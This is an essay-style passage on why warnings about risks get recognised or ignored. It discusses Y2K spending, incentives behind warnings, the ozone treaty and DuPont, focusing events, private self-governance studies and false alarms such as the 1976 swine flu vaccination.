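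A bank that failed to repair its accounts would lose its own customers, so it had a reason to pay for the work. It could also check the mechanism by setting the clock forward on a copy of its system. The deadline was fixed, so a manager who wanted to postpone the work could not claim that the danger might arrive later.

Even so, most owners were slow to act. Programmers had known about the problem since the 1980s, but organisations began to take it seriously only in the mid-1990s, and President Clinton did not set up a council to coordinate the American response until February 1998. An organisation may benefit from prevention even when the people who run it do not. A manager who paid for repairs in 1985 would have spent that year's budget on a problem that would fall to whoever held the job in 2000.

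The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates that Y2K work cost A$12 billion in Australia and up to US$500 billion worldwide. He suspects the Australian figure is too high, because the federal government estimated the cost of its own programme at only A$544 million, even though it was more systematic than most organisations.

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The most serious failure reported from Australia or New Zealand in the first hours was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. A few failures elsewhere did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received the wrong result from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome.

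### The dispute over whether the repairs were needed

Quiggin argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent on the Y2K problem. He would have repaired in advance only the few systems whose failure would be intolerable and fixed the rest if they broke, a policy called "fix on failure". His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year, and several Western governments planned to evacuate diplomats from Eastern Europe, but computers in all these places kept working.

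Defenders of the repairs replied that such countries relied less on computers. Quiggin thinks this plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy, and he points out that countries with older programs should have had more trouble. The defenders also said that other countries had benefited from American work. This is partly convincing, because a firm that corrects a widely used program can send the correction to customers everywhere, but Quiggin says that in that case perhaps Australia should have relied on the Americans too.

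Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear before 2000 arrived. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. The forecast was good, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks. If such failures are independent, seeing none in the first 35 per cent is compatible with about five in the rest, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Repairs may also partly explain why no critical failures were reported in 1999.

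Programmers who did the work tend to remember it differently. In the comments on Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, a software engineer described finding faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. Another commenter thought that Australian welfare payments would have failed for hours or days. Quiggin agreed that the repairs were a success in large organisations with critical systems that depended on dates, but he objected to what happened elsewhere. His own organisation mainly produced reports, and it was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

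The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the less important systems. On these, the evidence favours Quiggin. The American council's final report said that most faults could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone, and many small businesses seem to have managed that way. Other writers disagree about the spending as a whole. Keith Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, argued within a week of the new year that the benefits had exceeded the costs. But according to Quiggin, neither the Australian nor the American government published a serious comparison of costs and benefits, so the share of the spending that was wasted can only be guessed.

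If much of the Y2K spending was wasted, someone must have had a reason to spend it. Consultants profited from the alarm, but Quiggin thinks they only amplified an existing concern. He puts more weight on how managers expected others to judge them. Suppose a repair costs $1 million and prevents a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. It saves $100,000 on average, so the firm should not buy it. But a manager who refuses may lose her job and face a lawsuit if the loss occurs, whereas a manager who pays for a needless repair can say that it worked. Before 2000, the Australian Treasury had suggested that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence (The Canberra Times, *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*), but few officials had anything to gain from repeating this.

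The year 2000 problem fits the interests view well, although it is not a clean test. When firms and governments began to respond in the mid to late 1990s, interests were largely aligned and no visible event had occurred. Experts agreed that two-digit years would cause errors but not on how serious they would be. The mechanism was much easier to check than the effects of breathing small amounts of lead for twenty years, so supporters of the mechanism view can also cite the case.

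### Warnings against interest

Interests also affect how much a warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose a scientist would risk her career by warning about a chemical her company makes. If she would warn 30 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 3 per cent of the time when it is not, her warning is ten times as likely when the danger is real, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 10. A campaigner's warning about the same chemical multiplies the odds by only 1.5 if he would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 60 per cent of the time when it is not.

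These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates. The table shows what they imply for a listener who initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the chemical is dangerous.

| Speaker | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Company scientist | 53% | 7% |
| Campaigner | 14% | 3% |

A listener learns little from the company scientist's silence, because she would probably have kept quiet anyway. The campaigner's silence is more informative. Warnings from about six campaigners, each judging independently, would be as strong evidence as one warning from the company scientist.

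The multiplier of 10 applies when the listener picked the scientist before knowing what she would say. In a company with 50 such scientists, the chance that at least one would warn about a harmless chemical is 78 per cent. If the listener knows only that at least one has warned, the odds that the chemical is harmful should rise by a factor of about 1.3. The number of scientists who have warned therefore matters much more than whether any have.

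Graham was a heavy smoker who at first doubted that cigarettes caused lung cancer, so his conclusion in 1950 deserved extra weight. Teague's conclusion deserved even more, but R.J. Reynolds did not publish it. Companies have the strongest reason to hide the warnings that would be most persuasive, so the public may hear mainly from campaigners, whose warnings it has some reason to discount.

By the same reasoning, in the year 2000 dispute, the officials' admission that most faults were easy to fix is better evidence than their praise for the repairs, since they had run the repairs and could be expected to call them a success. Quiggin had mocked the scare in 1999 and could be expected to call the repairs a waste, so his admission that large organisations needed them is also better evidence than his criticism. Warnings from AI firms are harder to classify, because calling a product dangerous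 may invite regulation but also advertises its power.

### Resistance without payment

Graham doubted that smoking caused cancer, although nobody paid him to. He seems to have been reluctant to believe it, as many smokers were, even though smokers had the most to gain from knowing the truth. People may resist a conclusion because it is frightening, would force them to change a habit, or conflicts with the values of their group. Kahan found this last kind of resistance when he asked Americans who counted as an expert.

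Some of the companies' denials may have been sincere. A lawyer who had represented the industry recalled that in 1953 many of its officials thought the claims that smoking caused lung cancer were unsubstantiated and would prove false. Oreskes and Conway argued that the prominent physicists who helped manufacture doubt, first about tobacco and later about climate change, acted largely out of hostility to government regulation.

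Interests are better defined narrowly, as what people would gain or lose from prevention, even though interests in this sense do not explain all resistance to warnings. A supporter of the interests view could count fear, habit and political loyalty as interests too, but then no refusal to accept a warning could be evidence against the view.

Money may matter more for how long resistance lasts. Graham changed his mind within about two years of starting his study, when the patients' histories contradicted him. The cigarette companies had the same results and much more evidence, yet they resisted for more than forty years. Graham is only one case, and many smokers never changed their minds. But a smoker who stops believing the reassurances can simply stop repeating them, whereas a company that stopped in 1954 would have risked losing customers and being sued by the people it had harmed.

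## Ozone depletion, a case that three views claim

DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), changed sides much sooner than the cigarette companies did. It began defending the chemicals in 1974, when two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1986 it endorsed an international limit on their production. Governments agreed on a treaty the following year. People who credit expert consensus, a causal mechanism or aligned interests all cite this episode, and its dates are documented well enough to test their claims.

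### How CFCs destroy ozone

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s as a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Lovelock assumed they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would end up.

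CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with much in the lower air, so they drift up intact into the stratosphere. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and free a chlorine atom. For one common CFC the reaction is:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and passes it to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

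ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle. It may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground and damage skin. In 1971 researchers estimated that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, according to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

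Chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory, but calculating how much ozone would disappear was much harder, because at least 192 chemical reactions take place in the stratosphere and most models included about 150 or fewer. The forecasts also depended on how fast industry grew. If CFC emissions rose by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent, the projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater.

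### From spray cans to a treaty

Molina and Rowland published their theory in June 1974, but it drew little attention until they presented it at a chemists' conference in September. DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont executive told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". The company also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health.

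Its customers acted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Oregon banned them in aerosols, and a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. American consumer demand for aerosol sprays fell by more than half. In 1978, before anyone had shown that the ozone layer was getting thinner, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants except for essential uses.

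Then the forecasts became less alarming. The academy had predicted that 16 per cent of the ozone would eventually disappear, and in 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its controls to other uses. But the academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 suggested a loss of only 2 to 4 per cent. Members of the American delegation to international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977.

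In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. The loss appeared each southern spring and soon became known as the ozone hole. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused it.

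More than sixty countries attended the September 1987 meeting that produced the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze three related chemicals, called halons, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts. Almost immediately afterwards, scientists announced that research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, inside the ozone hole.

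In March 1988 NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000.

Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by more than 95 per cent. The 2022 scientific assessment for the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty.

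### A prediction eleven years before the hole

The mechanism view best explains the first years. Molina and Rowland described the danger eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and the United States restricted aerosols in the meantime. American producers had strong reason to resist, since the country used nearly half the world's CFCs. The only change since 1973 was Molina and Rowland's explanation, in steps that others could check, of how a seemingly harmless gas could damage the ozone layer.

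The explanation was incomplete, however. Molina and Rowland's cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce low in the polar stratosphere, so it could not have produced the Antarctic hole. Researchers later found that in the dark polar winter, ice clouds provide surfaces on which stable chlorine compounds react and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO. The cycle then continues without loose oxygen atoms:

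ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

As with the Castle Bravo bomb, the people who understood the subject best had left out reactions that made the result much worse. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would deplete ozone but did not foresee how suddenly or where. Their mechanism was good enough to justify a precaution but was a poor guide to how large it should be.

European governments had access to the same chemistry but did much less than the United States. They thought the evidence was too speculative to justify the cost, and mostly relied on voluntary codes for industry. A checkable mechanism was therefore not enough for the risk to be recognized, and something else must explain why the American and British governments reacted so differently.

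### What scientists agreed on in September 1987

Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), attributes much of the treaty to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and in some cases took over the channels through which officials made decisions. He considers their influence on the United States and DuPont their most important achievement, because it changed the choices facing every other government and firm.

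DuPont's conduct gives Haas some support. The company hired the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland in the early 1980s. In June 1986, he and his colleague Joe Steed tested what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

Haas's argument is weaker for the American government. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members he identified, who include Molina and Rowland but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and his superior at the State Department. If the community includes the people who made American policy, it influenced that policy almost by definition.

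The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate* (2006), argues that ambitious policy did not need scientific consensus. He notes that governments agreed to strict rules on ozone while the science was uncertain, but to much weaker ones on climate change despite a large consensus. He thinks success depended on an expectation that governments would act and on pressure from countries that took the lead. Benedick (2005) gave this view some support when he told a Senate committee that the treaty had imposed real costs to guard against "speculative future dangers". By contrast, Ian Rowlands, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, considers scientific consensus necessary for such treaties, along with tolerable costs and fairness between countries.

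Grundmann and Rowlands can both be right, because scientists agreed on some claims about ozone and not on others. In 1986 a detailed review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. Most specialists accepted this but did not agree on what had caused the Antarctic hole. *Nature* published an article called "The Great Ozone Controversy" in the month the treaty was signed. The Harvard chemist Michael McElroy did not tell Congress until October, a month later, that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible. Sunstein lists the Ozone Trends Panel's findings among those that helped lead to the treaty, but the panel reported six months after governments signed it.

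So Grundmann's claim holds only in a narrower form. Governments acted before there was consensus on the cause of the hole or the size of the danger, but there was already near-consensus that CFCs would deplete ozone if production kept growing.

The treaty's ambition is also open to question. In 1986 EPA officials said that chlorine would keep building up in the atmosphere unless CFC production fell immediately by 85 per cent. This is because CFCs break down so slowly. Suppose the air holds 100 units of CFCs, and each year one unit breaks down and industry adds seven. The total would stop growing only if industry cut its emissions to one unit, a reduction of about 86 per cent. If industry halved its emissions to 3.5 units, the total would still grow, by 2.5 units a year instead of six.

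Negotiators accepted the smaller cut partly because models suggested that it would keep losses small. The EPA expected the treaty to limit global ozone loss to 1.9 per cent by 2050. The Ozone Trends Panel soon found losses of about that size over the northern hemisphere, although the two figures cover different areas. Governments did not agree to end production until 1990, after scientists had settled the cause of the hole. The consensus seems to have affected how far governments went more than whether they acted.

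### Why DuPont changed sides

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont supported the treaty because it expected to gain from it. The American aerosol ban had left producers with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation. European firms went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market.

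The substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. Few firms could make them, and refrigerator manufacturers could afford them because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont later planned to meet up to 40 per cent of former CFC demand with one family of substitutes. At five times the old price, sales of that size would bring in twice the old revenue. But no customer would pay five times as much while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs and to apply the restrictions to its European competitors too.

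DuPont's CFC patents had already expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998) in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*. The popular explanation that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were about to expire is therefore wrong.

It is harder to say whether substitutes came before the threat of regulation. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, after the attack on aerosols, but found them too toxic or too expensive. It stopped paying for the research in the early 1980s, when forecasts of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. By 1986, with the EPA calling for deep cuts, industry said it could develop substitutes within five years. European rivals suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe only limited progress. Frieherr's report from the time, *Can Chemists Save The World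 From Chemists?*, describes how the search for substitutes became a race after the treaty and DuPont's decision to comply with it.

So DuPont's research seems to have followed the threat of regulation. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that this is partly true but argues that treating regulation as the main source of the new technology overlooks the power firms had because they controlled technology. The two accounts are compatible. Officials would probably have found it much harder to press for deep cuts in 1986 if chemists had not already known which compounds to develop.

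DuPont's decision in March 1988 to phase out CFCs is harder to explain by profit alone. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace's campaigning report *Du Pont* quotes the letter against the company. Twenty days later DuPont announced the phase-out. The main new information in between was the Ozone Trends Panel's report. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had effectively chosen substitutes in 1986 and only sped up the change in 1988, knowing that the report would lead to stricter rules. They may be right, but in that case the science still determined the timing, even if the company's interests made the decision easy.

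In 1974, prevention was firmly against DuPont's interests. Those interests changed largely because consumers and regulators had accepted the 1974 warning and made CFCs less profitable. The interests view explains why DuPont supported a treaty in 1986, but not why Americans had begun to restrict CFCs more than ten years earlier, when producers were still fighting restrictions.

### What the treaties were worth to the United States

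Sunstein applies a similar argument to governments. He thinks the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain far more than it would spend, and rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, because it expected the opposite. The table uses the estimates he cites, in 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto. The last column shows the minimum probability of the warning being true that would make the policy worthwhile, assuming no benefits if the warning was false and the same costs either way.

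| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 0.6% |
| US makes the Montreal cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 1.5% |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | Not worthwhile even if certain |
| US makes the Kyoto cuts alone | $0 | $325 billion | Not worthwhile even if certain |

If American officials believed these figures, they did not need scientists to agree on the ozone theory, because a 1 per cent chance that it was right would have been enough to justify the ozone treaty. On the Kyoto figures, even complete agreement about climate change would not have made the Kyoto treaty worthwhile for the United States. This explains the contrast Grundmann noticed at least as well as his own theory does.

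The exact numbers are less reliable than the contrast between them. The EPA's estimate for ozone counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and gave heavy weight to those far in the future. A later estimate for the whole world, which stopped at 2060, put the benefits at about $1,130 billion, less than a third of what the EPA had expected for the United States alone. It put the costs at $235 billion. On those global figures, the treaty was worthwhile if the theory had at least about a 21 per cent chance of being right.

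The Kyoto estimates are also contested. They come mainly from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein acknowledges that others put the damage from climate change much higher, and says he is explaining what American officials believed, not endorsing the figures.

The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how many more measures are needed to address it. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, similarly treats ozone as a "tame" problem and climate as a "wicked" one, and calls the resemblance between them superficial. Both objections help explain why the costs differed so much, so they do little to weaken Sunstein's main point.

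Britain's conduct also supports his argument. Britain resisted cuts in CFCs, an important export for the chemical company ICI, but supported the Kyoto Protocol. By 1997 British greenhouse gas emissions were already 5 per cent below their 1990 level, so its target of an 8 per cent cut was easier to meet than it looked. If British governments had cared more about the environment than American ones, one would expect them to have led on both problems.

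The timing limits how much Sunstein's account can explain, however. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration shortly before the treaty, but by then the United States had restricted aerosols for nine years and had been calling for an international aerosol ban since 1983. The council could also estimate how many cases of cancer the treaty would prevent, and weigh that benefit against the costs, only because it accepted the chemists' account of how CFCs would cause cancer.

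### Whether the Antarctic hole moved the negotiators

The negotiators had to formally set aside the Antarctic hole because nobody could yet explain it. They compared possible CFC limits using models that could not reproduce the hole, and the American skin cancer estimates were based on a gradual loss of ozone over populated countries.

Diplomats, voters and companies had nevertheless heard about the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", and think fear of it drove the negotiations. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in the spring of 1986, and DuPont announced its support for limits that September. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and their virtual elimination. Even so, Benedick recalled in a later talk that few observers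 during the negotiations expected governments to agree on strong controls.

The discovery of the ozone hole does not seem to explain governments' positions on its own, since they all learned of it at the same time and still disagreed widely. The United States proposed a 95 per cent cut and the European Community a freeze, and they agreed on a 50 per cent cut. Britain urged caution, even though its own scientists had discovered the hole. It supported a complete phase-out only later, after scientists had explained the hole and ICI had seen that it could profit from substitutes.

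The discovery of the ozone hole probably brought the treaty forward and may have made it stricter. Its effect is difficult to separate from those of the 1986 scientific review and DuPont's change of policy, because all three came within about eighteen months of one another. The discovery cannot explain why the United States recognised the danger, since American firms and regulators had acted years earlier.

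Johnson Wax, Oregon and a federal task force first responded in 1975, before any visible event had occurred. At the time, experts could check most steps of the mechanism but had not agreed on how much ozone would disappear. Prevention was against the producers' interests but cost consumers little.

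## Visible events, missed warnings and false alarms across many cases

The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans years before anyone found the ozone hole. This order is unusual according to the fourth view, which holds that visible events bring recognition. Its supporters expect most warnings to go unheeded until an accident or a measurement makes them hard to ignore. A single case cannot settle whether they are right, but several researchers have compiled larger sets of cases that include disasters, early precautions, missed warnings and false alarms.

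### Why an argument may have to wait for an event

A legislator doesn't have time to deal with every problem. She can put off responding to a warning about a possible oil spill for a year and nobody will notice. Once oil is on the beaches, voters will ask what she is doing about it.

Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and traces the idea to the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood. Major changes tend to come when the streams briefly meet, in what he called policy windows. A window may close before anyone can draft a new proposal, so it helps to have one ready. For example, an engineer who has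 already drafted a rule requiring double hulls can propose it the week after a tanker breaks up.

An event can also change who takes part in a decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that Kingdon's account has difficulty explaining why many policies stay the same for long periods when so much could disturb them. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed this to policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Someone who warns about such an issue will probably be writing to the people who already run it, whereas a disaster brings in others. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in a policy area. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, and these groups often then tried to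 widen or contain the issue. An event may therefore succeed when even a better argument would not, because the people who rejected the argument no longer decide alone.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Birkland argues that public anger at the damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The spill seems to have prompted action on a risk that was already recognised, since Congress had been arguing about such a law for so long. When Congress first took up these bills in the 1970s, experts agreed that spilled oil does damage, the mechanism was clear and earlier spills had made the damage visible, but prevention was against the interests of the firms that shipped the oil.

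The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to its intangible effects and to politics that were already polarised. Some writers say the accident stopped the construction of new American reactors, but utilities had begun to retreat years earlier. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 and cancelled nine of the 191 plants planned or under construction. The utilities did so because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. In 1975, when the Rasmussen report assessed American reactor safety, experts could trace how a reactor might fail but could not estimate within a factor of 100 how often it would. Prevention was costly for utilities, and no American power plant had yet had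 an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

### Scientists and firms that restrained themselves

Loke's study of self-governance by private actors provides some support for the visible-event view. Loke spent one or two hours on each of 20 leads and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it concerned a technology, and whether the risk fell on third parties, with the first two criteria counting double. Seven cases seemed similar enough to AI development, but Loke dropped one, an American aviation law, for lack of information. The other six were Szilard's campaign for secrecy, the Asilomar conference, and efforts to govern publication in biology journals, synthetic biology, the manufacture of synthetic DNA, and nanotechnology.

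Loke found five factors that seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- Events had made the risk seem plausible.
- The government looked as if it might step in if nobody else acted.
- The field was small. Four companies, for example, controlled 80 per cent of the market for synthetic DNA.
- Gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported the effort. Big drug companies pressed DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.
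- Scientists with strong credentials backed it.

Loke's main conclusion is about the first factor. Nanotechnology had no comparable event, and the effort to govern it failed. Loke therefore doubted that abstract arguments alone would make AI developers restrain themselves, and suggested identifying in advance which events could serve as alarms.

However, some of the events Loke counts did not show that a danger was real. The approach of war made a German bomb more frightening, but it did not show that a chain reaction would work. Biologists stopped work in 1974 because some experiments might be dangerous, although no one had fallen ill. In both cases, Loke's two most successful, people acted before anything had demonstrated the harm. The study better supports the weaker claim that warnings succeed more often when something in the news makes them seem relevant.

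The study also provides little evidence about interests. Loke planned to score how much the actors' interests conflicted, but found that an hour's research on each case was not enough. Loke also looked for distinct efforts, and so probably missed industries that gradually came to govern themselves.

### Attempts to act ten years ahead

Those who think argument can persuade people before harm occurs can reply that people sometimes prepare for dangers long in advance. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for clear examples among 20 leads on attempts to address a problem at least a decade ahead. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A case scored highly if people acted many years ahead against a severe and novel threat that other scientists were not much concerned about, if the solution was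 specific to that threat and required a complex prediction, and if there was little feedback on whether it was working. The number of years accounted for 20 of the 44 points of weight, and the lack of feedback for 10.

None of the 19 cases with enough information scored higher than Szilard's campaign, which Korzekwa rated at 7.24 for comparison. The average was 5.6, slightly below the score for Asilomar. AI Impacts concluded that it had found no clear example of a prescient action, but thought six cases promising enough to investigate further. It describes five of them:

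- Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance in 1945 (7.11)
- Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop encryption that quantum computers could not break (6.80)
- preparation for solar storms that could damage power grids (6.74)
- the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (6.14)
- efforts to protect the Cavendish banana from a spreading fungus (6.12)

The sixth appears to be Fukushima (6.74), which Korzekwa rated as suitable for further research as three of the five.

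The highest score is probably too generous. AI Impacts says that Fleming spoke more than 20 years before anyone documented penicillin-resistant bacteria. But in the same lecture, Fleming said that resistant microbes were easy to produce in the laboratory and that resistance had occasionally arisen in patients, so he was extrapolating from something that had already happened.

Most of the other cases were similar. On a scale where 10 would mean no feedback, the average was 3.8 and no case scored above 7. Even preparations that at first seemed to have been made without feedback had some. Swiss planners preparing mountain defences against an invasion could watch how equipment and tactics performed in other countries' wars, and officials in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes. The cases scored better on how early people acted. If all the criteria had counted equally, the number of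 years in advance would have had the highest average score.

The survey is evidence against the claim that people act only after a disaster, but it fits a milder version of the visible-event view, that people can act many years ahead but usually have smaller or similar events to learn from. AI Impacts left open whether efforts to reduce the risk from advanced AI will have such feedback, or whether AI is unusual in allowing only one attempt.

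These scores are rough. Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80 per cent above his low ones, and more than half the cases might have scored higher than Szilard's.

### Delays that outlasted the event

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013, collect cases in which the response came late. The first volume has 14 case studies. For leaded petrol, about half a century passed between a public hearing and the start of a phase-out. The delay at Minamata, in Japan, was shorter but is harder to explain with the visible-event view.

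In the 1950s, people who ate fish from Minamata Bay developed a disease that could kill them or leave them with severe mental and physical disabilities. Officials identified it in 1956, and investigators attributed it to waste from a factory owned by Chisso, Japan's largest chemical manufacturer. The government did not stop the discharge or ban eating the fish. According to the European Environment Agency, Chisso hindered research into the cause, and the government put industrial growth ahead of public health. The government did not concede that methylmercury was responsible until 1968, after Chisso had stopped using the process that produced it. Doctors at first missed the harm to unborn children because they had wrongly agreed that the poison could not cross the placenta.

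When officials identified the disease in 1956, its effects were plain to see, but experts had not agreed on which poison was responsible or traced how it acted. Prevention was also against the interests of Chisso and of a government that wanted growth. People had been visibly ill for twelve years by the time the pollution stopped. A visible event leads those who can act to do so only if they have to answer for it, and Chisso and the government could leave the families around the bay to suffer the harm.

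The agency gives several reasons for such delays. Some problems were new and hard to understand, and the information officials had about others was poorly evaluated. Companies and established scientists resisted, and institutions tended to favour the short term and the status quo. A visible event can help with the first two difficulties, but it doesn't remove the reasons for resistance.

### How many alarms were false

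For the first volume, the agency's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, most from a few books and articles whose writers thought governments overreacted to risks. They drew on an earlier journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

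Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases qualified. The table shows how many cases in their list received each verdict.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
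| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a 1977 rule requiring cancer warnings on products containing the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned.

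The swine flu case began with a visible event. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Earlier new strains had always led to major epidemics, and two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that one was due.

In March President Ford asked leading experts whether to vaccinate the whole country, and they voted unanimously in favour. The vaccine would cost about $135 million, while the much milder pandemic of 1968 had cost $3.9 billion. Assuming the vaccine would prevent the whole loss from a similar pandemic, the programme was worthwhile on these figures alone if the chance of one was above about 3.5 per cent.

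One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed his idea, partly because officials thought it would take too long to distribute the doses. Later, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. The programme went ahead, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

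Within two months, a visible event and unanimous expert advice had brought to the government's attention a danger that did not exist. The event was an outbreak at Fort Dix, where the soldiers' illness was real but could not show what the virus would do next. When Ford acted in March 1976, most experts expected the virus to return, and interests were largely aligned. Experts could describe how the virus would spread but could not test whether it would.

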